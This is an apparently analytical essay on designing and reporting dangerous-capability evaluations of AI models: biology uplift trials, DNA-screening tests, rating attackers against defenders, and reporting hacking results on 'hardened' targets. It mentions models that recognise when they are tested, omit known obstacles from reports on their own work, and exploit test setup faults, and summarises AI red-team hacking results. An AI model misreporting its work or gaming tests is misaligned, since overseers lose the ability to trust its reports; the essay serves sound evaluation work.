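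It isn't obvious whether AI helps novices or trained scientists more. Novices have more to learn, but scientists ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. In a planning exercise in 2024, OpenAI compared 50 biologists with PhDs to 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, though neither increase was statistically significant. Two years later, Anthropic found a significant improvement in a planning exercise with PhD-level biologists, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

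Hands-on trials have mostly used novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, for example, had ten participants from Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked at a laboratory bench before. With five people in each group, only a very large effect would be statistically significant. There is much less public evidence about how much AI helps trained scientists in the laboratory, even though they are already closer to being able to do harm.

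| Test | Participants | Setting | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Real laboratory, eight weeks | No significant difference |
| Los Alamos | 10 novices | Real laboratory | Too small for a firm conclusion |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | On screen, up to 13 hours | 4.2 times as accurate with AI |
| AISI | Non-experts | Written plans that AISI checked in a laboratory | Almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan |
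| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written plans | Small gains, not significant |

### Who supplies the laboratory and materials

Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory with the right materials somewhere in it. They also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry their own results through from beginning to end. A real novice would have to find equipment, buy materials without arousing suspicion and join the steps together. In simplified form,

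p(result) = p(getting a laboratory and materials) × p(completing the work) × p(nobody stopping it).

Each factor assumes success on the ones before it. The trial measured something like the second factor. To use invented numbers, if a novice has a 6% chance of completing the work, a 20% chance of getting everything needed, and a 50% chance of not being stopped, the overall chance is 0.6%. The trial's success rates are therefore probably higher than the rates for similar people starting from nothing.

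The trial didn't necessarily overestimate uplift, because AI could also help with the other factors. In Anthropic's trials in 2025, novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, AI notably improved the plans, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. A laboratory trial that supplies everything can't detect this kind of help.

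The quality of the laboratory can also change the size of the uplift, and even whether it seems to go up or down. Suppose the success rates are as follows (again invented):

| Laboratory | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well equipped | 40% | 55% | 15 points | 1.4 |
| Improvised | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 |

AI seems to help more in the well-equipped laboratory if the tester subtracts the success rate without AI from the rate with it, but more in the improvised laboratory if the tester divides the rate with AI by the rate without it. Testers should report both rates so that readers can make either comparison. They can safely study poor conditions by using harmless materials and removing one piece of equipment at a time. They can also give participants a budget and ask them to order harmless supplies themselves.

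Automated laboratories may eventually make hands-on skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. People still had to build it, prepare the supplies and fix some equipment failures, and its developers didn't test whether novices could use it for dangerous work. A future trial could measure how much of the difficulty automation removes by giving some participants an automated laboratory and others an ordinary bench.

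Even a large uplift in laboratory success may increase the danger by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five. They associated this result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The estimate is only their judgement, but it makes sense if they expect other obstacles to stop many of the people who master the laboratory work.

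### What the comparison group may use

Uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use. Suppose 2% of novices succeed with textbooks alone, 6% with the internet, 9% with the internet and last year's AI, and 12% with the internet and a new model. The new model's uplift is then 10, 6 or 3 percentage points, depending on the comparison group.

Hong and colleagues' comparison group could use the internet but not AI, which is close to the baseline in Google's framework. This is a good way to measure how much AI in general has added, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a new model, because people can already use older ones. For that decision, the tester should add a third group that uses the best model already available.

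AI use in the comparison group shrinks the measured difference, but a little of it does not matter much. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use. Even if those four got the full benefit of AI, they would reduce a true difference of 15 points to only about

15 × (1 − 4/76) ≈ 14.2 points.

If half the comparison group had used AI in this way, the measured difference would have been 7.5 points, and a trial of this size would probably have been too small to detect it. Testers should therefore forbid AI use in the comparison group and record any that occurs. They should still compare participants by the group they were originally assigned to, because people who break the rules may differ from those who don't.

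### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can upgrade the software that screens their customers' orders. AI tools for designing proteins can produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, which the software may not recognise.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested DNA and RNA screening software entirely on computers, without making any proteins. They generated over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to Heise's *Study*. The developers then improved the software, and the researchers tested it again.

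| Version of the software | Detection of altered sequences |
|---|---|
| Before the update | Not reliable on every tool; thousands of variants got through |
| After the update | 97% on average, among the variants most likely to still work |

The 97% figure comes from *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which describes the same project. The figure excludes variants that were less likely to keep their function, according to computer predictions. GlobalSpec points out that nobody knows how well the remaining variants would work in practice, so the 3% that the software missed aren't necessarily dangerous.

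The average across tools can also hide a weak one. In a hypothetical case where three tools detected 99% of the variants and the fourth detected 91%, the average would be 97%, but variants ordered from a supplier using the fourth tool would get past screening three times as often as the average suggests. Some suppliers may not have installed the update, and some may not screen at all. For a realistic estimate, a tester needs to know how many suppliers use each version.

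As with lie detectors, testers also need to count false alarms, so they should include harmless orders in the test. A supplier's staff have to review flagged orders, and they may start approving them carelessly if too many are false alarms.

Testers should run variants from both old and new design tools through both old and new versions of the software, as they should with AI attackers and defenders in hacking tests. They should also test the updated software on variants its developers have never seen. Otherwise, a high score may show only that the developers fixed the failures they already knew about.

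### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel biological or chemical weapons, and testing for each requires different trials. All work in these trials should use harmless substitutes.

| Part of the trial | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People with basic technical training | A well-funded team with recent PhDs but no world-leading specialist |
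| Task | Reproduce work that others have already done | Solve a research problem without a published answer |
| Obstacle of most interest | Carrying out the work correctly | Scarce scientific expertise |
| Comparison | Similar people with ordinary resources | Similar teams with the best AI models of 2023 |

The trial by Hong and colleagues matches the first column much more closely, though not perfectly, because many participants probably had less technical training than the threshold assumes. It provides almost no evidence about novel weapons, because a model could be poor at teaching a beginner to handle samples and still give an experienced team the idea it was missing.

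A successful trial with an experienced team wouldn't show that AI can teach a novice the laboratory work needed for a known weapon, because the team's members could already do that work.

Trials for the novel-weapons threshold are also harder to run, because each team counts as one observation. With ten teams in each group, even a true rise in success from 10% to 70% would be statistically significant only about two-thirds of the time. Testers will probably have to rely more on tests of the model's own scientific judgement. Turner (2026) describes one of these, OpenAI's Bio-Probe, in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, and testers compare its predictions with 21 results from seven academics. The results are unpublished, so the model can't have learned them in training, but 21 is a small number. The same document covers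 a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out a workflow with harmless organisms by itself. Neither test has human participants, so they measure what the model can contribute but not whether a team would recognise a good suggestion and make it work.

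## Combining results against opponents of different strength

A tester with results against several opponents can plot them by opponent strength, average them or turn them into a rating. The plot should come first, because neither the average nor the rating shows how the results change as opponents get stronger.

To draw one, the tester runs the same AI system against graded opponents, meaning several opponents of different strength, and keeps its tools, time and starting position the same. Suppose that two attackers each make 20 attempts against each of five defenders. (The results are invented.)

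| Defender | Attacker X's success rate | Attacker Y's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 40% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

X is more dangerous to a badly defended company, and Y to a well-defended one. Y's flat curve may mean that Y is exploiting a weakness all five defenders share, which is a reason to read the logs.

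Averages from real tests can hide just as much. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that their attacker took 41% of the flags across eight undefended networks. It took every flag on the four smaller networks but only 8 of 25 on one of the large ones.

Testers need to measure each defender's strength without using the attacker under test. If they rank the defenders by how often that attacker failed, the curve of its success rate against defender strength will slope downwards even when the differences between defenders are due to chance. They could instead use the failure rate of older attackers, or the time each defender takes to contain a standard attack.

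The differences in strength between one opponent and the next also have to be small. On the 30-machine network, the attacker took about 20 flags when a defender guarded one machine and none when a defender controlled all 30. A defender controlling 10 or 20 machines would have shown where the attacker began to fail.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Comparing attackers that faced different opponents requires a common scale. The best-known one is Elo, which comes from chess:

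P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

- P is the probability that the attacker succeeds.
- A is the attacker's rating.
- D is the opponent's rating.
- The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions that set the size of a point. With these values, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

If an attacker succeeds 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so its lead is

A − D = 400 × log₁₀(9) ≈ 382 points.

Against an opponent 400 points stronger than itself, the attacker succeeds

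1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model is the Elo model without the logarithms. The attacker has a positive strength a = 10^(A/400) and the defender has a positive strength d = 10^(D/400), where A and D are their Elo ratings. The attacker succeeds with probability P = a ÷ (a + d), so an attacker with nine times the defender's strength succeeds 90% of the time.

Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. *DataTrace* (2026) rates AI agents against diagnostic tasks. A rating of 1500 there means that an agent is evenly matched with the tasks in that pool, and it doesn't correspond to any absolute level of skill.

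Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts against each of three defenders, rated 1000, 1200 and 1400, and succeeds 15, 10 and 5 times. The best-fitting rating is where the expected number of successes equals the actual number, 30. At a rating of 1200, the formula gives expected success rates of 76%, 50% and 24%, or 30 successes in total, so the attacker's rating is 1200. *LLM CHESS* (2025) uses this method to rate language models from games against opponents of known strength.

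An attacker with 20, 10 and 0 successes would get a rating of 1200, and so would one with 10, 10 and 10. If all attackers face the same opponents equally often, ratings put them in the same order as simple averages. Ratings become useful when the attackers faced different opponents, but even then the tester should publish the curve too.

### Ratings in AI evaluations

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses nearly the same formula, with the difficulty of a question in place of an opponent's rating. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks:

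score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. The extra parameter, α, sets how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. In a hacking test, α could distinguish a defender that stops every attacker below a certain level from one that stops attackers more haphazardly.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates hacking ability on a similar scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that Chinese model close to Claude Opus 4.6. But the ratings are based on software flaws and capture-the-flag challenges that don't respond to the attacker. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers 192 models, also uses fixed questions.

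Games provide better evidence about opponents who respond. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to 147,015 contests between 39 models in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on AI systems. It tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that the attackers' success mostly followed an S-shaped curve as a function of the capability gap between attacker and target.

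One rating can still combine different abilities. In the first release of the game ratings, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than 4 points apart. Opus 5 beat Sol in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. Two equally rated hacking systems could differ in the same way, with one better at finding software flaws and the other at using stolen passwords.

### Perfect records

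An attacker that wins every time has no finite Elo rating. The formula predicts some losses at any finite rating, so a higher rating always fits a perfect record better. An attacker that always loses has the same problem in the other direction.

Software can still produce a number by penalising extreme ratings, but the number then depends on how strong the penalty is. Plomecka and colleagues use such a penalty when deciding which matches to run next. With a penalty as strong as theirs, 12 wins in 12 attempts against an opponent with a fixed rating give a lead of about 306 points. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the same wins give a lead of about 484.

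*LLM CHESS* searches for a rating only within 400 points of the opponents tested, but no finite rating fits a perfect record. Reporting a lower limit for the rating or adding a stronger opponent is more honest.

### Cycles

If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can describe the results, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. In rock-paper-scissors, the best fit gives all three moves the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for any match between two different moves, although the winner is always certain.

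Attackers in a hacking test usually face companies rather than each other. One attacker may beat a company with old software but fail against one with weak passwords, while another does the reverse. Their results then rank the two companies' strength in opposite orders.

When results depend on matchups, the choice of opponents can also decide the ranking. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a duplicate of Rock to rock-paper-scissors. Paper now beats two of its three opponents, so it would come first in an Elo ranking, although nobody has become better at the game. The study's method, which is based on game theory, still rates all the moves equally. Similarly, a tester who adds five near-copies of one network to a test set favours whichever attacker is good at attacking that network.

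*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes an extension of Elo that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. For a danger test with only a few opponents, a table of every attacker's results against every opponent is simpler and loses no information.

### Opponents stronger than any in the test

Predictions for opponents far outside the tested range depend on the assumed curve. The table compares Elo's curve with one based on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 283 points.

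| Opponent's lead over the attacker | Success rate on the Elo curve | Success rate on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 200 points | 24% | 24% |
| 400 points | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 800 points | 1.0% | 0.2% |

A tester would need about 4,000 attempts against the opponent with a 400-point lead to reliably tell the curves apart. Against the opponent with an 800-point lead, the curves' predicted success rates differ by a factor of four. In 1,000 attempts, one curve predicts 10 successes and the other 2.

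Both curves also fall towards zero, but real success rates may not. If 3% of even the best-run organisations have a forgotten server with a default password, an attacker that always finds it will succeed against at least 3% of them. Some item response models include a minimum success rate to allow for this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that the minimum is useful when success is possible without ability.

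Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had scored well on them, so most of the data came from the flat part of the curve. Similarly, a defender that has beaten every attacker so far may be weaker than its fitted rating.

### Small samples

A perfect record also leaves a lot of uncertainty about the success rate itself. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. If its true success rate were p, and the runs were independent, the chance of 12 successes would be p¹². The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

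p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%.

For an attacker that fails 12 times in 12, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%.

Two-sided limits, which many papers report, would be 74% and 26%.

| Independent attempts | Lower limit if all succeed | Upper limit if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

A defender that stops 12 attacks out of 12 might still lose to one in five. Showing that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time takes about 300 failed attempts in a row. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. A company deciding whether to release a model could afford that, but testing would be slow if each run took 15 hours and the tester had only one copy of the range.

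Each limit on a success rate corresponds to a difference in ratings. For an attacker that wins 12 times out of 12, the lower limit is 78%, which corresponds to a lead of about 219 points, so the attacker is probably at least that much stronger than its opponent.

An attempt gives the most information about a rating when the two sides are evenly matched, because an expected result adds little. The information is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the success rate. This product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Plomecka and colleagues therefore ran more matches between similar models. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of their allowed matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. This took 62% fewer matches than playing every allowed match.

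A tester checking a danger threshold shouldn't copy this completely. If the threshold is about hardened targets, the attempts against hardened targets matter most, even if the attacker nearly always loses.

### Why several flags in one run aren't independent

Counting flags instead of runs makes a sample look larger than it is. On Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' undefended 30-machine network, the attacker took 20 flags. If the 30 machines were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 47% to 83%.

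But all ten web servers had the same flaw, and one default password worked on both the web servers and the employees' computers. The ten flags the attacker missed were on databases behind a single service that it never found. In another run, the attacker might find that service and take all 30 flags, or miss the web servers' flaw and take none. Both outcomes are far outside the interval.

A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the flags are worth:

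effective trials = total flags ÷ (1 + (flags per run − 1) × ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between flags in the same run, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always stand or fall together. With ten runs, six flags per run and a correlation of 0.8, the 60 flags are worth

60 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 12 trials.

A single run gives no way to estimate ρ, so testers need to repeat the whole attack.

Plomecka and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in their own system. In two games played by teams of two, it counted each contest as four results and so reported confident rankings of the models too early. In simulations of one of the games, 1.7% of these confident rankings were wrong. Counting each contest once reduced this to 0.3%.

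Dependence can also make two rates harder to compare. In the matches between AI teams in *Cybersecurity AI*, a quick patch by one team makes the other team's attack more likely to fail. *Cybersecurity AI* treated attack and defence results as independent and called this conservative. But if one rate tends to be high when the other is low, their difference varies more than it would if they were independent. The test may therefore have overstated the evidence that patching succeeded more often than attacking.

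Repeated runs on one network also can't show how an attacker would do on others, only how often it succeeds on that one. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Running an attacker once on each of 12 networks gives a better estimate of its success rate on networks of that kind than running it 12 times on one.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses roughly 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks (METR, 2026). Models typically attempt each task eight times. To calculate confidence intervals, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and runs, which avoids treating similar tasks as unrelated. A tester with several networks could likewise draw random samples of networks, then of whole runs on each.

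### When both sides improve

The Elo formula depends only on the difference D − A, so the success rate stays the same if attacker and defender gain the same number of points. For example, if a 2025 attacker is rated 1200 and a 2025 defender 1400, and the 2026 versions are each rated 200 points higher, the 2026 attacker has the same success rate against the 2026 defender as the 2025 attacker had against the 2025 defender.

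| Attacker | Against the 2025 defender | Against the 2026 defender |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | 24% | 9% |
| 2026 version | 50% | 24% |

Pairing the newest attacker with the newest defender gives 24% in both years, although the risk to an organisation that kept its 2025 defender has doubled.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a test stays hard when AI defenders improve along with attackers. But the two sides may not improve at the same rate. On the MHBench networks, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker, yet on the two networks it defended, it did about as well as Opus 4.6.

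### Linking old opponents to new ones

Results against a fixed reference opponent stay comparable for as long as testers can run it, but it is no longer useful for comparing new attackers once they all beat it. Updating the opponent keeps the test hard, but a 40% success rate against this year's defender can't be compared directly with 40% against last year's. Testers can get most of both advantages by running some attackers against both the fixed and updated opponents.

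Suppose one attacker succeeds 90% of the time against the old defender and 24% of the time against the new one. The attacker is then 382 points stronger than the old defender and 200 points weaker than the new one, so the new defender is about 582 points stronger than the old one. If a later attacker faces only the new defender and succeeds half the time, it should also be about 582 points stronger than the old defender, and would beat it about 97% of the time.

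The accuracy of the link depends on the results behind it. If the 90% came from 18 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% interval for the attacker's lead over the old defender is roughly 130 to 770 points. Errors also build up over several updates. Four links in a row, each with an independent error of about 60 points, have a combined error of about 120 points. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) carries each link's uncertainty into later estimates, and testers should do the same with opponents.

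AI attackers are well suited to linking results across opponents because a model with fixed weights can face any number of them without changing, whereas people get tired and remember earlier tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar point about exams, where having every person answer every question is rarely feasible. The main risk is that a company withdraws the model.

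This happened to METR when it updated its tasks in January 2026, increasing their number from 170 to 228. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available (METR, 2026). The length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old tasks, but every 131 days on the new ones.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' results on an old and a new set of tasks. If the new tasks had changed every model's result by the same factor, the slope between the old and new results on a logarithmic scale would have been 1. It was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so the update stretched the scale as well as shifting it. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both sets. Few evaluators have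 that many attackers, so they should choose ones that span the whole range of ability.

Plomecka and colleagues fix the average rating of 15 unchanged models so that new opponents can join without moving the whole scale. CAISI keeps two older hacking benchmarks in its calculations for a similar reason. A model's rating is less certain when it is tested on only one benchmark. NIST gives Kimi K3 a wider interval than other models because its hacking score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

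Testers have to link results against the old and new defenders before attackers start beating the old one every time. If an attacker always beats the old defender or always loses to the new one, its results can't be used to measure how much the defenders differ in strength. Zero Energy already has this problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and both Astra models solved every run they completed.

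One remedy is to weaken a strong attacker. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives each AI system a separate rating for each token budget, so the same model can serve as several attackers of different strength. AISI could lower GPT-6.2 Astra's token budget on Zero Energy until it succeeds about half the time, then use the same budget on the next range. If Astra fails every run there, AISI could raise the budget until it sometimes succeeds, then repeat Zero Energy with a budget between the two budgets.

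## Reporting a result together with the opponent it was obtained against

In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could break into many "hardened" systems. Irregular, which tested the same model, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Both statements appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and readers can't tell whether the statements conflict unless they know what each tester attacked.

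### What "hardened" meant for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI relied heavily on tests in which its own security experts had the model attack a browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. The model had the source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (other AI agents it could direct).

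In 29 hours, the model found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to stop a web page from controlling the computer. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked the model to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

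Irregular ran three sets of tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the first set, which consists of short tasks in three areas.

| Irregular's test | What the model had to overcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack | Infrastructure such as firewalls and file servers | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | Flawed programs and weak cryptography | 85% | 100% |
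| Short tasks: evasion | Existing security and monitoring tools | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Current software and hardware with no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

A news story could accurately report either the 100% for network attacks or the 52% for evasion, but the 52% should matter more to a company with a security team. Evasion seems to be improving slowly, since an earlier model averaged 49%, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. The comparison is only rough, because Irregular may have changed the tasks in between.

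An attack's overall chance of staying hidden can be far from the 52%. If an attack had to get past monitoring tools at five separate points, with an independent 52% chance at each, it would stay hidden only 0.52⁵ ≈ 4% of the time. The chance would be different if the model always beat some tools and never beat others.

The difficulty labels in FrontierCyber also need careful interpretation because Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, as its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains. A model can therefore do better on a harder tier, as Astra did when it solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. If those are a random sample of similar challenges, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 35%, so the result is only weak evidence that Astra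 can't solve challenges of this kind.

Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" or say whether it means the Elite challenges. OpenAI uses "hardened" for a different kind of target, the JavaScript engine in ExploitBench, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) uses it for yet another, Zero Energy.

| Target | What is known about its protection | GPT-6 Astra's result |
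|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine (OpenAI) | Ordinary release protections where the version supported them, but no full browser | Full score, starting from known flaws |
| Browser (OpenAI) | Some protections missing at first, then the official release | Success after 29 hours, then 12 more |
| Operating system (OpenAI) | A "hardened configuration", details unpublished | Full control within 12 hours |
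| "Fully hardened" targets (Irregular) | Undefined | No successful attacks |
| Zero Energy (EconoTimes) | A company network with published protections and nobody responding | 11 of 11 completed runs |

OpenAI's and Irregular's findings probably don't conflict. The two organizations used different targets, and Irregular's models had no access to the public internet. Irregular's browser test shows how much the configuration matters. Astra found and exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox, a step that OpenAI's experts included.

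OpenAI's and Irregular's results may still conflict on browsers. Many people would call the official release of a major browser fully hardened, and by that definition OpenAI saw a kind of success that Irregular didn't. Outsiders can't check, because neither organisation has named its targets.

A model can meet OpenAI's threshold in two ways, and only the one about previously unknown flaws requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's summary of its finding matches that condition, but the expert-led tests OpenAI describes in detail cover only two targets. Irregular's results add previously unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases. The public evidence for "many" is weaker than the evidence for "hardened", although demanding a long list before adding safeguards would be too strict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) replaces "hardened" with "well-protected", which is easier to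 read but no more precise.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) extends the Critical rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but this second Critical rating doesn't clarify what "hardened" means. The card lists the evaluations that informed the rating separately from those that were only informational, so readers can see which opponents the rating depended on.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to the new card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its own work. Testers should therefore write their account of a run from the logs, not the model's summary.

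### A reporting form

A tester can prevent most of this confusion by filling in a short form for every opponent. The last column shows the form filled in for OpenAI's browser test.

| Item | What to report | GPT-6 Astra against the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Who or what it was, with version and date | A widely used browser, name withheld |
| Skill and tools | Results against a standard attack, and which protections were on | Some protections missing at first, then the official release |
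| Knowledge | What it knew about the attacker and its own weak points | Doesn't apply, since nobody was defending |
| Warning and head start | What it was told, and how long it had to prepare | None |
| Incentives | What it gained by resisting or lost by failing | Doesn't apply |
| What it had to protect | The attacker's goal, and what the opponent had to keep working | Control of the computer when the browser opened a file |
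| Attacker's starting access | Accounts, position, information and tools | Source code, debugging tools and the web |
| Attacker's budget | Time, tokens, money and human help | 41 hours in total, up to 64 subagents, no expert guidance; cost not published |
| Attacker's safeguards | Which were on, and whether anyone tried to evade them | Not clearly stated for this test |
| Runs and uncertainty | All attempts, including failures, with an interval | Number of attempts not published |
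| Result without the opponent | The same attack with the defence removed | No separate test |
| Setup faults | What went wrong, and which way it probably moved the result | Protections missing from the first copy |
| Real targets | Which ones the opponent resembles, and which it doesn't | People using that release |

The most important missing detail is the number of attempts. One success in one attempt and one success in 50 both show that the attack is possible, but they would lead to very different estimates of how often it works. Publishing the number wouldn't help an attacker find the flaw.

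On the form, "result without the opponent" means the result of the undefended run in hacking, the control group's result in persuasion, and the false alarm rate in deception. In biology, the tester removes the AI rather than the obstacle, so the form should give the success rates of the groups with and without AI. When a network has no defender to remove, results from an older model can at least show that the task isn't trivial.

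Testers should report setup faults on a separate line because these faults are common and often found only by reading the logs. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra the details of a flaw from 2023. Astra failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control of the program, which was not the way of beating the target that the test was meant to measure.

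In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to work out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI hadn't told them there was exactly one right answer, but some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

A fault can also make the form wrong, so the form should record what happened in the runs rather than what was planned. OpenAI reports that in some of Irregular's hacking evaluations, a configuration mistake gave models access to the public internet when the test was supposed to be isolated. A tester who had copied "no internet access" from the plan into the form would have published a false description of the attacker.

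### Rewriting three headlines

"AI beats hardest cyber test" is true of Zero Energy, but it leaves out almost everything on the form. In three sentences, the result is:

> In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of a simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs (95% lower limit: 78%), with its cyber safeguards off and no human help. The median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. The network had single sign-on, encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection, but nobody responded to the attack, AISI had switched off some Windows protections, and a misconfigured router in effect started the model inside the network. The result is most relevant to small company networks that have similar protections, no cloud systems and nobody watching, once an attacker has got in.

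A headline has to be shorter, but it can still mention the most important fact about the opponent. "AI takes over unguarded test network in 12 of 12 attempts" does this and is hardly longer than the original.

The headline of Constantin's article reported that the model beat the test "in five hours", which was only the fastest time. That time is still worth reporting further down, because a security team that needs six hours to respond would have been too late to stop that run.

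For persuasion, take the headline "Labels don't protect people from AI propaganda", based on the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues:

Messages about little-discussed policies, on which people tend to have weak opinions, moved American survey participants' opinions by 9.7 points on average. Telling participants that an expert AI had written a message made no detectable difference to its effect (95% interval for the difference: −1.7 to +2.0 points). This result doesn't show how such labels affect people with firm views, or people who also learn what the writer wants them to believe.

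For biology, the headline "AI doesn't help amateurs make viruses" could have come from the trial by Hong and colleagues:

In an eight-week trial in 2025, 4 of 77 novices (5.2%) with AI and the internet completed three harmless laboratory tasks that model the work of making a virus, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone. The difference was −1.4 points (95% interval −9.9 to +6.9), so AI could still have doubled a low success rate. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the models' safety classifiers were off. The trial didn't test trained scientists, newer models or the difficulty of getting supplies.

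### How older ratings describe an attacker

Security engineers have long rated defences by the attackers they can resist. Someone testing an AI attacker has to describe it by the defences it can overcome, but the older ratings still suggest some useful details to include.

Burglary ratings for safes are the simplest example. The door of a safe rated TL-30 by UL, an American testing company, must resist a skilled attack with common hand and power tools for 30 minutes. A TRTL-30 safe must also resist cutting torches. The 30 minutes include only the time the tools are working on the safe, so a burglar who stops to rest or change drills would need longer.

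The minutes are useful because a buyer can compare them with how long the police or a guard would take to arrive. In hacking tests, the times to takeover and to the first clear alert are useful for the same reason.

But the safe rating doesn't allow for an attacker who gets much faster every few months. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long on Zero Energy as GPT-6 Astra, which was released less than three months earlier. A burglar can also do only one person's work, while someone with enough money can run many copies of an AI system at once.

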